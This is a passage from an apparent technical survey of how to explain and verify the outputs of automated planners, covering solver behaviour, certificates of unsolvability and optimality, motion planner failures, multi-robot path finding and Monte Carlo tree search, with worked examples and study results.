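When they raised N to 3979, the search tree developed very deep, narrow branches that kept recurring, a sign that propagation was ruling out too little. The cause was a change in how the solver, Chuffed, represented variables; the model's rules and the search strategy were the same as before. Chuffed reasons with true-or-false statements about each variable, such as "x is at most 3". It creates all of these statements at the start when a variable has few possible values, but only as it needs them when there are many. Creating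 them as needed saves work at the start but weakens propagation. When the researchers forced Chuffed to create all the statements in advance, the earlier search pattern returned.

An engineer could not have found this switch by studying the model, because it happened inside the solver. The picture showed only that propagation became weak at a particular size, so someone still had to investigate the solver. A one-line message recording the change in how the solver represented these variables would have given the engineer the explanation. Tool builders could add a log of such automatic changes, which would be far smaller than the solver's search tree.

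In a second case, a model for simplifying drawings of dense networks was slow, and the display showed that Chuffed was working on variables it had introduced itself. The researchers named these variables in the model, expecting only a clearer picture. On a medium-sized problem, the running time fell from about 350 seconds to about 50. Adding constraints to remove equivalent solutions, which they had previously thought ineffective, then reduced it to about 7. Goodwin and colleagues explain that naming the variables led the solver to make different early decisions, and that the differences grew from there.

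The display was less successful with a vehicle-routing problem on which Chuffed did badly. Chuffed learns a new constraint from each failure, and the researchers could see that it rarely used these constraints again. The constraints let it skip only about 0.2% of the search, compared with 1.3% in a problem where learning works well. The researchers suspected that the model lacked the terms needed to express useful constraints, but they didn't confirm this or make the model faster.

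### Proving that no plan exists

A picture helps an engineer find a fault, but it cannot prove that a planner's answer is right. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans work, no plan has a lower cost, and any task it reports as unsolvable has no solution. A separate program can easily check that a plan works by carrying out its steps on the model. The other two guarantees concern every plan the planner did not return, so checking them requires a proof.

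Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, devised one for tasks with no plan. Their certificate is a set of states with three properties:

1. The set contains the start.
2. It contains no goal state.
3. No action leads from a state inside the set to a state outside it.

If all three hold, the agent can never leave the set or reach the goal. Suppose someone locks the final door on each route of the two-route example. The start and the four states along the routes then form such a set. It includes the start and excludes the goal, and each of the four remaining moves leads to another state in the set.

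Listing the states works for a set of five, but 20 yes-or-no facts allow more than a million possible states. The certificate therefore describes the set with a logical formula, written so that a checking program can test the three properties quickly. The set may include states that the agent could never reach, as long as the properties hold. The check does not depend on how the planner found the set, so one checker can work for many planners.

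Eriksson and colleagues tested certificates on 702 unsolvable tasks, giving the planner 30 minutes and the checker four hours per task, with limits on memory. They ran A* with hmax, a heuristic that ignores anything an action undoes and counts only the goal condition that is hardest to reach. This planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable without certificates and 136 with them, and the checker verified 123 of those certificates. With the merge-and-shrink heuristic, the corresponding numbers were 223, 191 and 155. The researchers had not optimised their software, but with losses this large an engineer would not want to produce a certificate on every run.

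In *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018), the same researchers criticised their earlier certificates for having little internal structure. When the checker rejected one, they found it hard to identify a reason short enough for a person to understand. Their new method builds a proof in steps, so the checker can identify a step that is wrong. A state is dead if no plan can pass through it, and the proof shows that more and more states are dead until they include either the start or every goal. One rule is that a set of states is dead if it contains no goal and its actions lead only to states in the set or to states already known to be dead.

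The new proofs also added less overhead in most tests. On nearly the same tasks, the planner with hmax solved 211 without producing proofs and 168 while producing them, and the checker verified 167 of those proofs. In one extreme case with merge-and-shrink, the new proof took up 60 kilobytes, compared with 19.2 gigabytes for the older certificate.

The checker also rejected the proofs that one planner produced in two groups of tasks. When Eriksson and colleagues investigated, they unexpectedly found that the planner's code computed a stronger heuristic than the one its developers had described in their paper. The stronger heuristic also used pairs of facts that can never be true together. Once the researchers added those pairs, the checker accepted the proofs. An engineer who had explained this planner from its published description would have described the wrong heuristic.

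### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Dold and colleagues add costs to the idea of a set that the agent cannot leave. Their certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of reaching it. To prove that no plan costs less than B, it must show that the set contains the starting state with cost 0, that every action taken from a pair in the set leads to a pair in the set, and that no pair in the set combines a goal state with a cost below B.

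For the two-route example, B is 4. The set can pair each state with any cost at or above a minimum: 0 for the start, 1 for the first state on either route, 2 and 3 for the second and third states on the safe route, and 4 for the goal. The starting pair is in the set. Each move on the safe route adds 1 to the cost, and the minimum also rises by 1. The risky move on the short route adds 5, so it reaches the goal at a cost of 6 or more. No action leads out of the set, and the set doesn't contain the goal at a cost below 4, so the safe route, which costs 4, is optimal.

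A* can write most of this proof as it runs, a practice called proof logging. When it takes a state from the queue, it records the state and its cost. For each state still in the queue at the end, the heuristic has to supply a proof that any route through that state would cost at least B. Dold and colleagues write the proofs as inequalities over 0/1 variables, which makes costs easy to add up, and check them with an existing tool called VeriPB. Its current manual, *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026), describes a formally verified backend.

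Dold and colleagues argue that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided the heuristic can supply its own proofs with constant-factor overhead. They show this for pattern databases, which are heuristics that use a table of the costs of solving a simplified version of the task. With hmax, one part of the proof has to cover every action, and for some actions the work grows with the number of facts in the task. The researchers analysed the algorithms but did not time any runs. A constant factor means that the relative slowdown does not grow with the size of the task, but it could still be 2 or 20, and an engineer would have to measure it. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that, for most kinds of planning, certificates of unsolvability or optimality can also be exponentially long in the worst case.

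A certificate's value depends on its format and checker being correct. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, gives a machine-checked proof that a valid certificate in the format of Dold and colleagues guarantees the minimum cost. Wang and Abdulaziz study planners for actions that take time and overlap. Making these planners produce certificates would require substantial changes, so Wang and Abdulaziz translate the planning task into a form that other software can certify. The result holds for the original task only if the translation is correct, so they verify the translation too.

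A certificate covers one answer to one problem. Behnke and colleagues warn against concluding from many verified answers that a planner is correct in general, and write that almost no planner is free of programming errors. They would rather prove the planner itself correct. Their version of A* and several heuristics have such proofs, but they have not yet verified the part that reads a problem file, so an error there could make the verified search solve the wrong problem.

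Writing checkers has been specialist work, but that may be changing. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build verified checkers for solvers, so nobody needs to trust the solvers themselves. One checker is for answer-set programming, another way of solving problems from a list of rules. It works from the original problem, not the solver's internal representation, which protects the engineer if that representation is wrong.

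### When a proof explains nothing

A valid certificate gives an engineer a very good reason to believe an answer, but it may not help them understand it. In the example with two locked doors, the certificate lists the five states the robot can reach. It does not show that unlocking either door would solve the problem, or that the doors are the only thing wrong. In a real warehouse, the certificate might be a formula over thousands of facts, most of them irrelevant to the fault. The planner uses that formula because a program can check it quickly, and a formula can be quick to check without teaching a person anything.

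The engineer may get more help from an "excuse", which is planning researchers' term for a change to the starting situation or the model that would make the task solvable. An excuse for the locked doors would be "if the door on the safe route were open". *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) points out that such an excuse does not explain why the task is unsolvable as it stands. But the excuse may be enough for a repair, and the certificate can confirm that the planner did not miss a plan.

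Certificates also don't show whether the model is right. If an engineer enters 1 instead of 4 as the penalty for the risk of falling, the short route's total is 3. A* will return that route, and a valid certificate will prove that no plan in that model has a lower total, but the robot will still fall one time in five.

To make certificates readable, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained one small network to describe a certificate in English and another to rebuild the certificate from the description. A separate program compares the rebuilt certificate with the original. If the description includes a state that isn't in the original, the rebuilt certificate should contain it too, and the comparison will expose the error. Of 420 test certificates, 90.0% passed this comparison, against 76.1% for the best pair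 of large language models they tried. The certificates came from financial compliance, so these results don't show whether the method can handle a planner's proofs, which can be far larger.

The comparison tests whether a description is faithful to the certificate by checking that everything in the rebuilt version was in the original. A description can therefore pass while leaving things out. Rodriguez and colleagues accept this for a path through many states, where a full list may be harder to read, but they note that omitting states from an invariant can undermine the proof. A description can also pass without being helpful. For example, "The robot can reach only these five states, and none of them is the goal" is faithful to the certificate for the locked doors, but it doesn't tell an engineer about the doors.

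## How can a robot motion planner account for its path or its failure?

The planners in the previous section choose among separate states and actions, but a robot arm moves continuously. Motion planning means finding a way to move from a start to a goal without collisions and within the robot's limits. A configuration describes the robot's whole pose, usually its position and the angle of every joint. A trajectory gives the robot's configuration at each moment. Engineers usually want a trajectory that satisfies every constraint, such as a speed limit, while minimizing a chosen quantity, such as energy use.

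If an engineer divides each joint's range into 36 positions, a six-joint arm has about 2.2 billion configurations, so searching a grid with A* soon becomes impractical. Engineers therefore often use planners based on random sampling or numerical optimisation, which fail in different ways.

### Random trees and adjusted trajectories

A sampling-based planner picks configurations at random. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the two routines these planners rely on. One checks whether a configuration involves a collision, and the other tries to join two configurations with a short movement. A common version, the rapidly-exploring random tree, grows a tree from the start by repeatedly picking a random configuration and extending the nearest branch towards it if the movement is collision-free. It continues until a branch reaches the goal. Some versions then use any remaining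 time to improve the path.

An optimisation-based planner begins with a guess at the whole trajectory, often a straight line from start to goal, even if that line passes through an obstacle. It makes small adjustments that reduce the cost or constraint violations, and stops when no small adjustment helps. The result is a local optimum, which is better than the trajectories close to it but may be worse than a very different one.

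Suppose a wall separates the two routes in the two-route example, where the short route has a cost of 6 and the safe route a cost of 4. An optimiser that starts with a guess near the short route can smooth that route but can't get past the wall in small steps, so it returns the short route. A sampling-based planner may find either route first. If it finds the short one and then runs out of time, it returns the short route too. Changing the starting guess can help in the first case, and allowing more time can help in the second.

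### What "no path found" can mean

Motion planners usually return either a trajectory or a notice of failure. *ERUPT* (2025) describes an extended-reality interface to MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning package. The interface displays the planning time and the number of points on the path when planning succeeds, and an error code when it fails.

When a motion planner fails to find a path, the task may be impossible or, as with other planners, the time limit may be too short. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) point out in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* that most sampling-based planners are only probabilistically complete. Given enough time, they will find a path if one exists, but they can run forever if none does. A timeout therefore doesn't show whether a path exists. Suppose the only path goes through a doorway, the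 planner needs one sample inside it, and each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing there. The planner will miss the doorway about 37% of the time if it stops after 1,000 samples, and about 0.7% of the time if it stops after 5,000.

An optimisation-based planner may fail on an easy task because its starting guess was poor. A badly set parameter can also make either kind of planner fail. For example, if every branch of a random tree must be a straight movement of 50 cm, the planner may never find a path round a tight corner, however long it runs.

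Rerunning the planner with more time, a different initial guess or different settings can help identify why it failed, but repeated failures don't prove that the task is impossible.

### Two planners that explain their results

In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (2021), Brandão, Canal and colleagues automated this kind of rerun. They first listed five places to look for a reason, each of which suggests a different repair.

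| Source of the reason | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The expected path uses more energy | Change how the planner measures cost |
| Constraints | The expected path breaks a speed limit | Relax the limit |
| Algorithm parameters | The planner stopped after 10 seconds | Allow more time |
| Robot design | The arm is too short | Build a longer arm |
| Environment | A table is in the way | Move the table |

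The researchers then built two prototypes and tried them on a simulated Toyota robot. The first uses TrajOpt, an optimisation-based planner. When planning fails, the engineer can ask about either the constraints or the starting guess.

To answer a question about constraints, the prototype solves the problem again with every combination of them. Three constraints have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. If a combination leaves out the target, the prototype still looks for a solution close to it. Among the solutions that avoid collisions, it selects one that balances a low cost-function value, a large number of constraints kept and a short distance from the target. In one simulation, the robot had to grasp a water tap without exceeding a speed limit. The prototype reported that the task would be possible if the speed limit were removed and the target were moved 15 cm. Other changes might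 also have worked, and the one it reports depends on the weights its designers chose.

To answer a question about the starting guess, the prototype tries random guesses until one works or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. In another simulation, the robot had to move its arm from above a table to below it, and planning from a straight-line guess failed. A different guess succeeded, so the prototype reported that the first had led to an infeasible local minimum, a trajectory that breaks a constraint but that no small adjustment can improve. If every guess fails, the prototype reports only that the problem is infeasible or hard.

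The prototype answers "why trajectory A and not B?" in three steps:

1. The engineer draws B by setting a few configurations along it, and the prototype checks whether B satisfies the constraints.
2. If it doesn't, the prototype looks for a valid trajectory close to B, called C, and asks whether the engineer meant that one.
3. The prototype compares the costs. If A is cheaper, it gives the cost as the reason. Otherwise, it reports that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to C.

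In the simulation, the researchers asked why the robot did not approach a handle from the front. The frontal approach they drew caused a small collision behind the robot's back. The prototype found a similar approach without the collision and reported that the original trajectory had a lower cost. This compares the original trajectory with only one frontal approach. The prototype favours trajectories close to the drawing, so it may have missed a frontal approach with a lower cost further from it.

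The second prototype uses a sampling-based planner, BIT*, which keeps improving its path until time runs out. To explain why the planner did not return B, the prototype runs it again with a much longer time limit and stops when the path comes close enough to B. In the simulation, the robot had 10 seconds to plan a path to a shelf, and the researchers asked why it did not go round the left side of a table. The planner found such a path after about 30 seconds, and the prototype gave the short time limit as the reason. The samples are random, so another run might need a different amount of time.

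### How experts explain a planner's output

The researchers showed these four results to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Their median satisfaction with each explanation was 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for how well their usual planners explain failures. The comparison favours the prototypes because the researchers chose four successful examples, while the participants rated their usual planners from general experience. Satisfaction also doesn't show that an explanation would help anyone repair a planner.

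Engineers can learn more from the written comments. Three participants objected that the planner should have tried several starting guesses by default. Software that can find a better guess to explain a failure can use the same guess to avoid the failure. Three others, one of whom wrote that "runtime is usually a symptom, not a cause", wanted to know why the path round the table took longer to find, for example whether it went through a narrow passage.

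*How experts explain motion planner output* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) reports how the experts themselves explained planners. It also had 29 participants, with the same median experience, who saw the same four explanations, so both papers almost certainly draw on the same group. Eleven were PhD students, ten postdoctoral researchers, five university faculty and two undergraduates, and one worked in industry.

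Participants answered a questionnaire about why planners typically fail or produce unexpected movements, and which automatic explanations would be useful. They also saw pairs of paths for two tasks, reaching a shelf behind a table and reaching the handle of a washing machine. For each pair, they had to assume that the planner had returned path A although path B was optimal, and suggest why.

The researchers sorted the answers into 37 kinds of explanation. Thirteen concern the method, such as too few samples, a poor starting guess, a wrongly pruned search tree or a software bug. Seventeen concern the problem, such as conflicting constraints or a cluttered environment. Six are requests for pictures, and the last is an admission that the reason is unknown. Many kinds of explanation therefore involve the algorithm, but the paper does not report how many experts gave each one.

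Participants gave most of their reasons about the method when the researchers asked what usually goes wrong. When asked which automatic explanations would be useful, they gave many more reasons about the problem. Brandão and colleagues take this as a sign that useful explanations should focus on the problem. But the experts may have already known the usual faults of their algorithms and wanted help with what they could not guess.

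The wording of the questions also affected the answers. If a planner returns a path that isn't the best one, the fault probably lies in the algorithm or its settings. Some participants instead answered that path A had a lower cost or that path B was outside the robot's workspace. Both answers contradicted what they had been asked to assume, so even experts can invent a sensible reason for a path that the planner chose badly.

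### Finding out what blocks the path

Planning software sometimes identifies why a step failed but does not make that information available to other programs. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a system in which one planner chooses the steps for a two-armed robot and another plans the movements. The motion-planning software displayed the details of each failed step only on screen, so the researchers modified it to extract details such as which objects would collide. The system sends these details, along with the failed action and the arm involved, to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model uses them to correct the task description.

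A list of collisions still doesn't prove that no path exists. Thomas and colleagues look for a proof by dividing the robot's configurations into a grid and at first treating every cell as free. Their program samples cells and marks those where the robot would hit something. After each round, it checks whether the marked cells separate the start from the goal. If one link of the arm hits an obstacle, moving the joints beyond that link can't end the collision, so the program saves time by marking all those configurations at once. An engineer can run it alongside an ordinary planner and wait for either a path or a proof that none exists. The proof applies to the grid, so the program could miss a real gap narrower than a cell.

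In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) also identify the obstacles responsible for a failure. Their program traces the boundary between safe configurations and collisions, and records which obstacle causes each part of it. If the boundary separates the start from the goal, the program lists the obstacles along it. In one example, two round obstacles block a simple arm, and removing either would open a path. The list is not always the shortest possible, and an engineer may have to remove the listed obstacles and run the program again.

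The program took about 3 to 7 seconds for arms with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds for arms with five. It ran out of memory with six joints, which many industrial arms have. If it traces the boundary too coarsely, it can also report that no path exists when one does. Rath and colleagues had no independent proof that their test problems were impossible. They assumed so because a sampling-based planner had found no path in 30 minutes, which is the kind of timeout their method is meant to replace.

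Another kind of explanation identifies the part of the task where every plan fails. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) proposes finding the points that every plan must pass through, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* reports the first one the agent can't reach. If every route to a shelf goes through a doorway and then an aisle, and the robot can reach neither, the engineer should start with the doorway. The method helps less when the routes share only the start and the goal, as in the two-route example with both final doors locked.

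Two further papers from King's College London explain why motion planners fail. *Generating Environment-based Explanations of Motion Planner Failure* (Liu and Brandao, 2024) identifies the objects responsible for a failure. *Robot Arms Too Short?* (Wu and Brandao, 2025) explains failures by optimising the robot's design.

### What developers of robot teams ask

Plans for several robots are harder to explain because each robot's path depends on the others. In *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed four experts whose work covered warehouses, mining, construction and computer games. They then surveyed ten experts, who commented on a draft list of questions and explanations.

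Some questions were about a single plan, such as why a robot waited so long for another. Others were about patterns, such as why congestion always occurs in the same place, or about performance, such as why one heuristic works better than another. Four of the ten questionnaire participants added a question about why the algorithm takes so long. Earlier research had addressed only a few of the questions on the final list.

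Participants noted that most real systems use algorithms that may miss a valid plan or return a poor one, so most explanations will have to be about the algorithm. A warehouse's planner can have thousands of robots to direct and has to replan while they move. Some computer games plan each character's path as if the others did not exist, and deal with collisions as they arise. A robot may wait because the planner happened to give another robot priority, even if a different order would have been better for both.

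One prototype explanation gave the priority a robot would need for its expected path to become optimal. Participants criticised such explanations for focusing on one robot and leaving out the effects on the others. They described how a small event, such as a robot blocking a path, can delay one robot after another until congestion forms far away. An engineer who investigates only the congested robots may never find the one that caused the problem.

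*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether contrastive explanations help people correct a plan for a team of robots. Each of the 22 participants checked six rescue plans for four robots and seven tasks. In four of the six scenarios, the researchers planted five errors in the description of the robots or tasks, such as a wrong speed. Participants could ask why a particular robot didn't have a particular task, and the software made a new schedule and new paths to compare with the original.

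People who were shown explanations that included the robots' capabilities and the tasks' requirements corrected 62.7% of the errors, while people who saw only a table of differences between the plans corrected 29.5%. The two groups correctly judged whether they had finished in only 18.2% and 22.7% of scenarios, respectively. The errors were all in the problem description, so the study does not show whether such explanations help with faults in the planning algorithm.

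### Plans that are easy to check

A planner can look for a plan that needs less explanation, rather than explain one it has already finished. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) presents a planner that does this for supervisors who must check that robots will not collide. The software divides a plan into periods of time and draws a picture of each, starting a new period whenever two paths would otherwise cross. Because the paths in a picture never cross, the supervisor can see at a glance that the robots stay apart. The planner looks for a plan that needs fewer pictures because it is easier to check.

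The planner extends conflict-based search, which first plans each robot's path as if the others were not there. If two robots would be in the same place at the same time, the search creates two alternatives, each forbidding a different robot to be there at that time. In each alternative, it finds a new path for the forbidden robot, and it repeats this until no collisions remain. Kottinger and colleagues' planner handles a plan that needs too many pictures in the same way. It picks a place where two paths cross and forbids one of the robots to be there at the time it would have passed.

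Limiting the number of pictures makes planning much harder. For a fixed number of robots, ordinary collision-free planning on a grid takes time polynomial in the size of the grid. Finding a plan with a limited number of pictures is NP-hard even for two robots, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The version that searches most directly for plans with few pictures nearly always exceeded its five-minute limit on a 33-by-33 grid.

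A faster version treats every square that another robot visits during a period as blocked for the whole period. It can miss valid plans, but it took about as long as ordinary conflict-based search. With 30 robots on the same grid, it reduced the number of pictures from about 24 to 6, but the paths were longer. In *Explainable Multi-Robot Motion Planning via Segmentation*, Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian reduced the number from seven to two in a warehouse example with nine robots. They found that the shortest paths generally need more pictures.

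*MAPS-X* (2020) applies the same idea to continuous movement. It works with planners that grow a tree, and adds a branch only if the plan so far stays within the limit on pictures. With three robots, it took about 30 seconds to find a plan that needed three pictures. But it plans for all the robots together, so its search space grows exponentially with their number.

These experiments measured the number of pictures, not how well supervisors use them. The pictures can show that a plan is free of collisions, but they don't explain why each robot takes its path. A developer who asks why a robot made a long detour may need to know that the planner added it so the plan could be shown in one fewer picture.

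## How can a decision made by Monte Carlo tree search be explained?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) bases each decision on statistics from many simulated futures, often thousands. The method became known through computer Go, where it raised programs from average to advanced amateur level, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021). Engineers have since used it for scheduling, vehicle routing and planning chemical syntheses. Explaining one of its decisions means finding out what happened in the simulations and how reliable their results are.

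### Five simulations by hand

The search begins with a tree that contains only the current state. Each simulation then has four steps:

1. Selection: the search follows actions already in the tree, choosing among them with a formula, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new state there.
3. Simulation: it plays on from the new state to the end of the episode, usually with random actions.
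4. Backpropagation: it adds the return to the records of every state it passed through in the tree, updating their visit counts and averages.

The formula in the selection step is usually an upper confidence bound (UCB):

UCB(a) = Q(a) + C √(ln N / n(a))

Q(a) is the average return of the simulations that took action a from this state. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, and n(a) is the number of those that took a. The engineer sets the constant C. The first term favours actions that have gone well. The second shrinks whenever the search tries an action and grows slowly while the search tries others, so the search eventually returns to actions it has rarely tried. This exploration happens inside the planner's simulations, so it takes computing time but causes no real falls, unlike exploration during training.

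In the two-route example, the robot has a choice only at the start, so the formula matters only there. The table shows a search with C = 2 in which every trip on the short route happens to succeed. The search tries each route once before it uses the formula.

| Simulation | UCB of the short route | UCB of the safe route | Route simulated | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untried | Untried | Short | 8 |
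| 2 | Tried once | Untried | Safe | 6 |
| 3 | 9.67 | 7.67 | Short | 8 |
| 4 | 9.48 | 8.10 | Short | 8 |
| 5 | 9.36 | 8.35 | Short | 8 |

Świechowski and colleagues call MCTS an "anytime" algorithm because an engineer can stop it at any moment and get its best answer so far. They define that answer as the action with the highest average return, but many programs choose the action with the most visits instead. Both rules pick the short route here because it has four visits and an average of 8 (though its true value is 4), while the safe route has one visit and an average of 6.

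The mistake requires four successful trips in a row, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A single fall would have prevented it, because even three successes and one fall average only 3.

Running more simulations works better than raising C to make the search explore more. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard value of C is √2, which scales to about 28 here because returns range from −12 to 8. With that value, the search simulates the short route three times and the safe route twice, and it goes wrong whenever all three short trips succeed, which happens about 51% of the time. The extra simulation of the safe route is wasted because that route always returns 6. With C = 2 and ten simulations, the search goes wrong only if nine short trips succeed, which happens about 13% of the time.

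### What visit counts and spread reveal

The averages alone, 8 and 6, give an engineer no sign that anything is wrong, but the visit counts do. At the usual 95% confidence level, four trips without a fall are compatible with any probability of a fall up to about 53%, and the short route is the worse choice if that probability is above 10%. The planner would need 29 trips without a fall to rule out a probability above 10% at the same confidence level.

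The spread of the returns is easier to misread. The true standard deviation is 8, but all four trips returned 8, so their standard deviation is zero, which looks like certainty. An engineer who knows that the model includes accidents should be suspicious of a small sample with no spread, because it probably means that the search hasn't sampled an accident yet.

Once the search has sampled some falls, the spread becomes a useful guide. If it has simulated the short route 20 times with four falls, the average is 4 and the standard error (the typical error of that average) is about 1.8. The safe route leads by 2, which is only slightly more than the typical error. After 64 simulations the standard error would be about 1, so the engineer could have more confidence in the ranking. A basic MCTS program stores only counts and totals, so an engineer who wants the spread has to make the program record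 it.

### Asking questions about the tree

A tree of thousands of simulations is too large for anyone to read in full. Baier and Kaisers built a prototype that answers typed questions about moves in two board games, and they make the tree manageable in two ways. Tree simplification selects the few states and actions that matter for a question. For example, to explain why a program preferred one move to another, the simplest version keeps only the current position, the two moves and the positions they lead to. Subtree summarisation then condenses everything the search found beyond those positions.

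The summaries use terms that players understand. The designer lists good and bad scenarios for the game, such as keeping a certain piece safe, and the program reports the proportion of simulations that reached each one. For the robot, an engineer could list "reaches the goal" and "falls". After the five simulations above, the program would report that the robot falls in 0% of trips on the short route, which is true of the simulations but badly understates the risk of falling on that route.

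The 2024 paper *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* takes a more mathematical approach to the same problem, using information theory to decide how to simplify the tree. Its method can calculate basic quantities for explanations while the search is still building the tree, with little extra computation.

The prototype has three commands for questions about a finished search. "Explain decision" first shows the moves the program expects next and their main alternatives. It then describes the position as a whole. In Connect Four, where players try to line up four discs, it colours each square by how strongly owning it correlates with winning in the simulations. Finally, it compares the recommended move with all the others as a group, for example by showing where each player is likely to complete a line.

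When the user asks "Why not" followed by a move, the program compares its recommendation with that move, and it can go into more detail because it has only two moves to cover. "Explore" lets the user step down the tree to a possible future position, ask the other two questions there and step back up. A developer can follow a branch to its end, where the program's estimates are based on only a few simulations.

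Some of the wording depends on confidence intervals, so the program may describe one move as "probably worse" and another as "definitely worse". This is a good way to express uncertainty in plain English, but it depends on how the program calculates the intervals. An interval based on the spread of the robot's four lucky trips would have zero width, and the program could call the safe route "definitely worse".

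Baier and Kaisers also describe commands that can remedy this sort of luck. "Think about", followed by a move, makes the program spend more simulations on that move and then report whether its recommendation has changed. "Expect response" repeats the search on the assumption that the opponent will answer a particular move in a particular way. "Search together" makes the program pause at important positions and ask the user what to do. These commands change the search as well as describing it, so an engineer can use them to check how stable a recommendation is. Baier and Kaisers did not test the commands on users.

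### Reasons from the search's own extras

Many MCTS programs include enhancements that make the search stronger, and each keeps its own records. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) uses those records to explain the search's decisions. The enhancements need no expert knowledge of a game, so the explainer can run in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games.

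One enhancement to Monte Carlo tree search tracks the best and worst results still possible after each move, and marks a position as solved when the two are equal. In a game of Breakthrough, in which players race their pieces across a board, the search proved that the program's chosen move wins within two turns, and the explanation includes this proof. From the averages alone, the preference would look narrow, since the chosen move's average result was equivalent to a 73% chance of winning and another move's to 70%.

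Bounds like these could help with the two-route example, although the program would need a version extended to handle chance events. That version would mark the safe route's value as settled at 6. The short route's value would remain unsettled, with a worst case of −12, even after four lucky trips.

Other enhancements record how well a move does in general. The move-average sampling technique (MAST) averages a move's results over every simulation that includes it, whatever the position. The N-gram selection technique (NST) does the same for short sequences of moves, so it can measure how good a move is as a reply. In another game of Breakthrough, three moves had clearly better MAST averages than the chosen one, but the chosen move scored far higher as a reply to the opponent's last move. A developer can infer that the program probably played the move because it was a good reply, even though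 it is usually mediocre.

Other enhancements use all-moves-as-first (AMAF) statistics, which treat every move the player makes in a simulation as if it had been made first, so a single simulation provides evidence about many moves. The search uses the AMAF scores to decide where to look next. This led to the oddest of the published explanations, for the move K12 in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. The program estimated a 54.91% chance of winning with K12, but according to the explanation, the move "was not chosen based on that metric". Ninety-five other moves had higher estimates. The highest, for M14, was 45.09 percentage points above K12's, or 100%. The reason given for choosing K12 is that M14 had a slightly lower AMAF score.

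The explanation leaves out how many simulations M14 received, and a developer would do well to ask. K12 had 1,111 visits, while Kowalski and colleagues report only five for K14. If the search visited M14 as rarely as K14, M14's perfect record comes from a handful of simulated games. The same explanation classes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins while calling the position balanced. That also makes sense if the program labels moves by their averages without checking how many simulations produced them.

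The developer could test whether AMAF determined the choice of move by switching it off and running the search again. Ranking the moves in the saved tree without their AMAF scores would not be enough, because AMAF had already influenced which moves the search simulated.

In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the program chose one move over another whose estimated chance of winning was 0.02 percentage points higher, because the chosen move had more visits. This explanation depends on the rule for choosing the final move, which an engineer can find in the code and change.

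Kowalski and colleagues describe their explainer as unfinished. They say its sentences are repetitive and too technical, and that consistent descriptions become harder to produce as the number of enhancements grows. They published examples but did not test the explanations on users.

### Checking an answer with logic

People would often rather ask a question in their own words than learn a set of commands, and researchers have developed two ways to let them. One translates the question into a formal statement and checks it against the tree, while the other gives the tree's data to a language model.

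*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) takes the formal approach. Its planner assigns passengers to vehicles in a bookable transport service, and its explainer is mainly for dispatchers with no technical background. A dispatcher fills in a template to ask, for example, whether a certain passenger will arrive late. The program turns the question into a formula in computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures. The formula for an on-time arrival begins with the operators A and G, which together mean "in every branch, at every point", followed by a condition on the arrival time.

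The program tests each state in the tree and records every violation. It then fills in a text template with the results. In one example, the search had simulated about 150 possible futures, the proposed vehicle missed the desired drop-off time about 10% of the time, and the delays ranged from 19 to 27 minutes. When asked about a vehicle the planner did not choose, the program first checks whether that vehicle would break a hard constraint, such as its number of seats. If it would not, the program compares its efficiency with that of the chosen vehicle.

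The logic guarantees that the answer matches the tree, but the tree is only as accurate as the simulations. In the two-route example, "in every branch, at every point, the robot is upright" is true of the short route after four lucky trips. The program would correctly verify the statement, even though the robot falls one time in five. An and colleagues also say the percentages come from the expanded states that violate the formula. Because MCTS adds more states where it searches more often, a share of the states in a tree is not necessarily a probability, though a dispatcher would probably read it as one.

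Eighty-two people took part in the evaluation, and about 40% of them had no knowledge of MCTS. For each of five scenarios, they rated the written explanations, a map of the vehicles and a drawing of the search tree on a five-point scale. The written explanations scored highest in every scenario for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. Technical participants also preferred them, though by a smaller margin than the others. The study counted anyone with at least a basic understanding of MCTS as technical, so it doesn't show what a developer of such planners would prefer. It also didn't test whether the explanations helped people notice a bad decision.

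*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that lets people type questions freely. A language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the logical statement. Ordinary code evaluates the statement on the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. For general questions about the method, the system looks up passages in a knowledge base of about 3,000 words.

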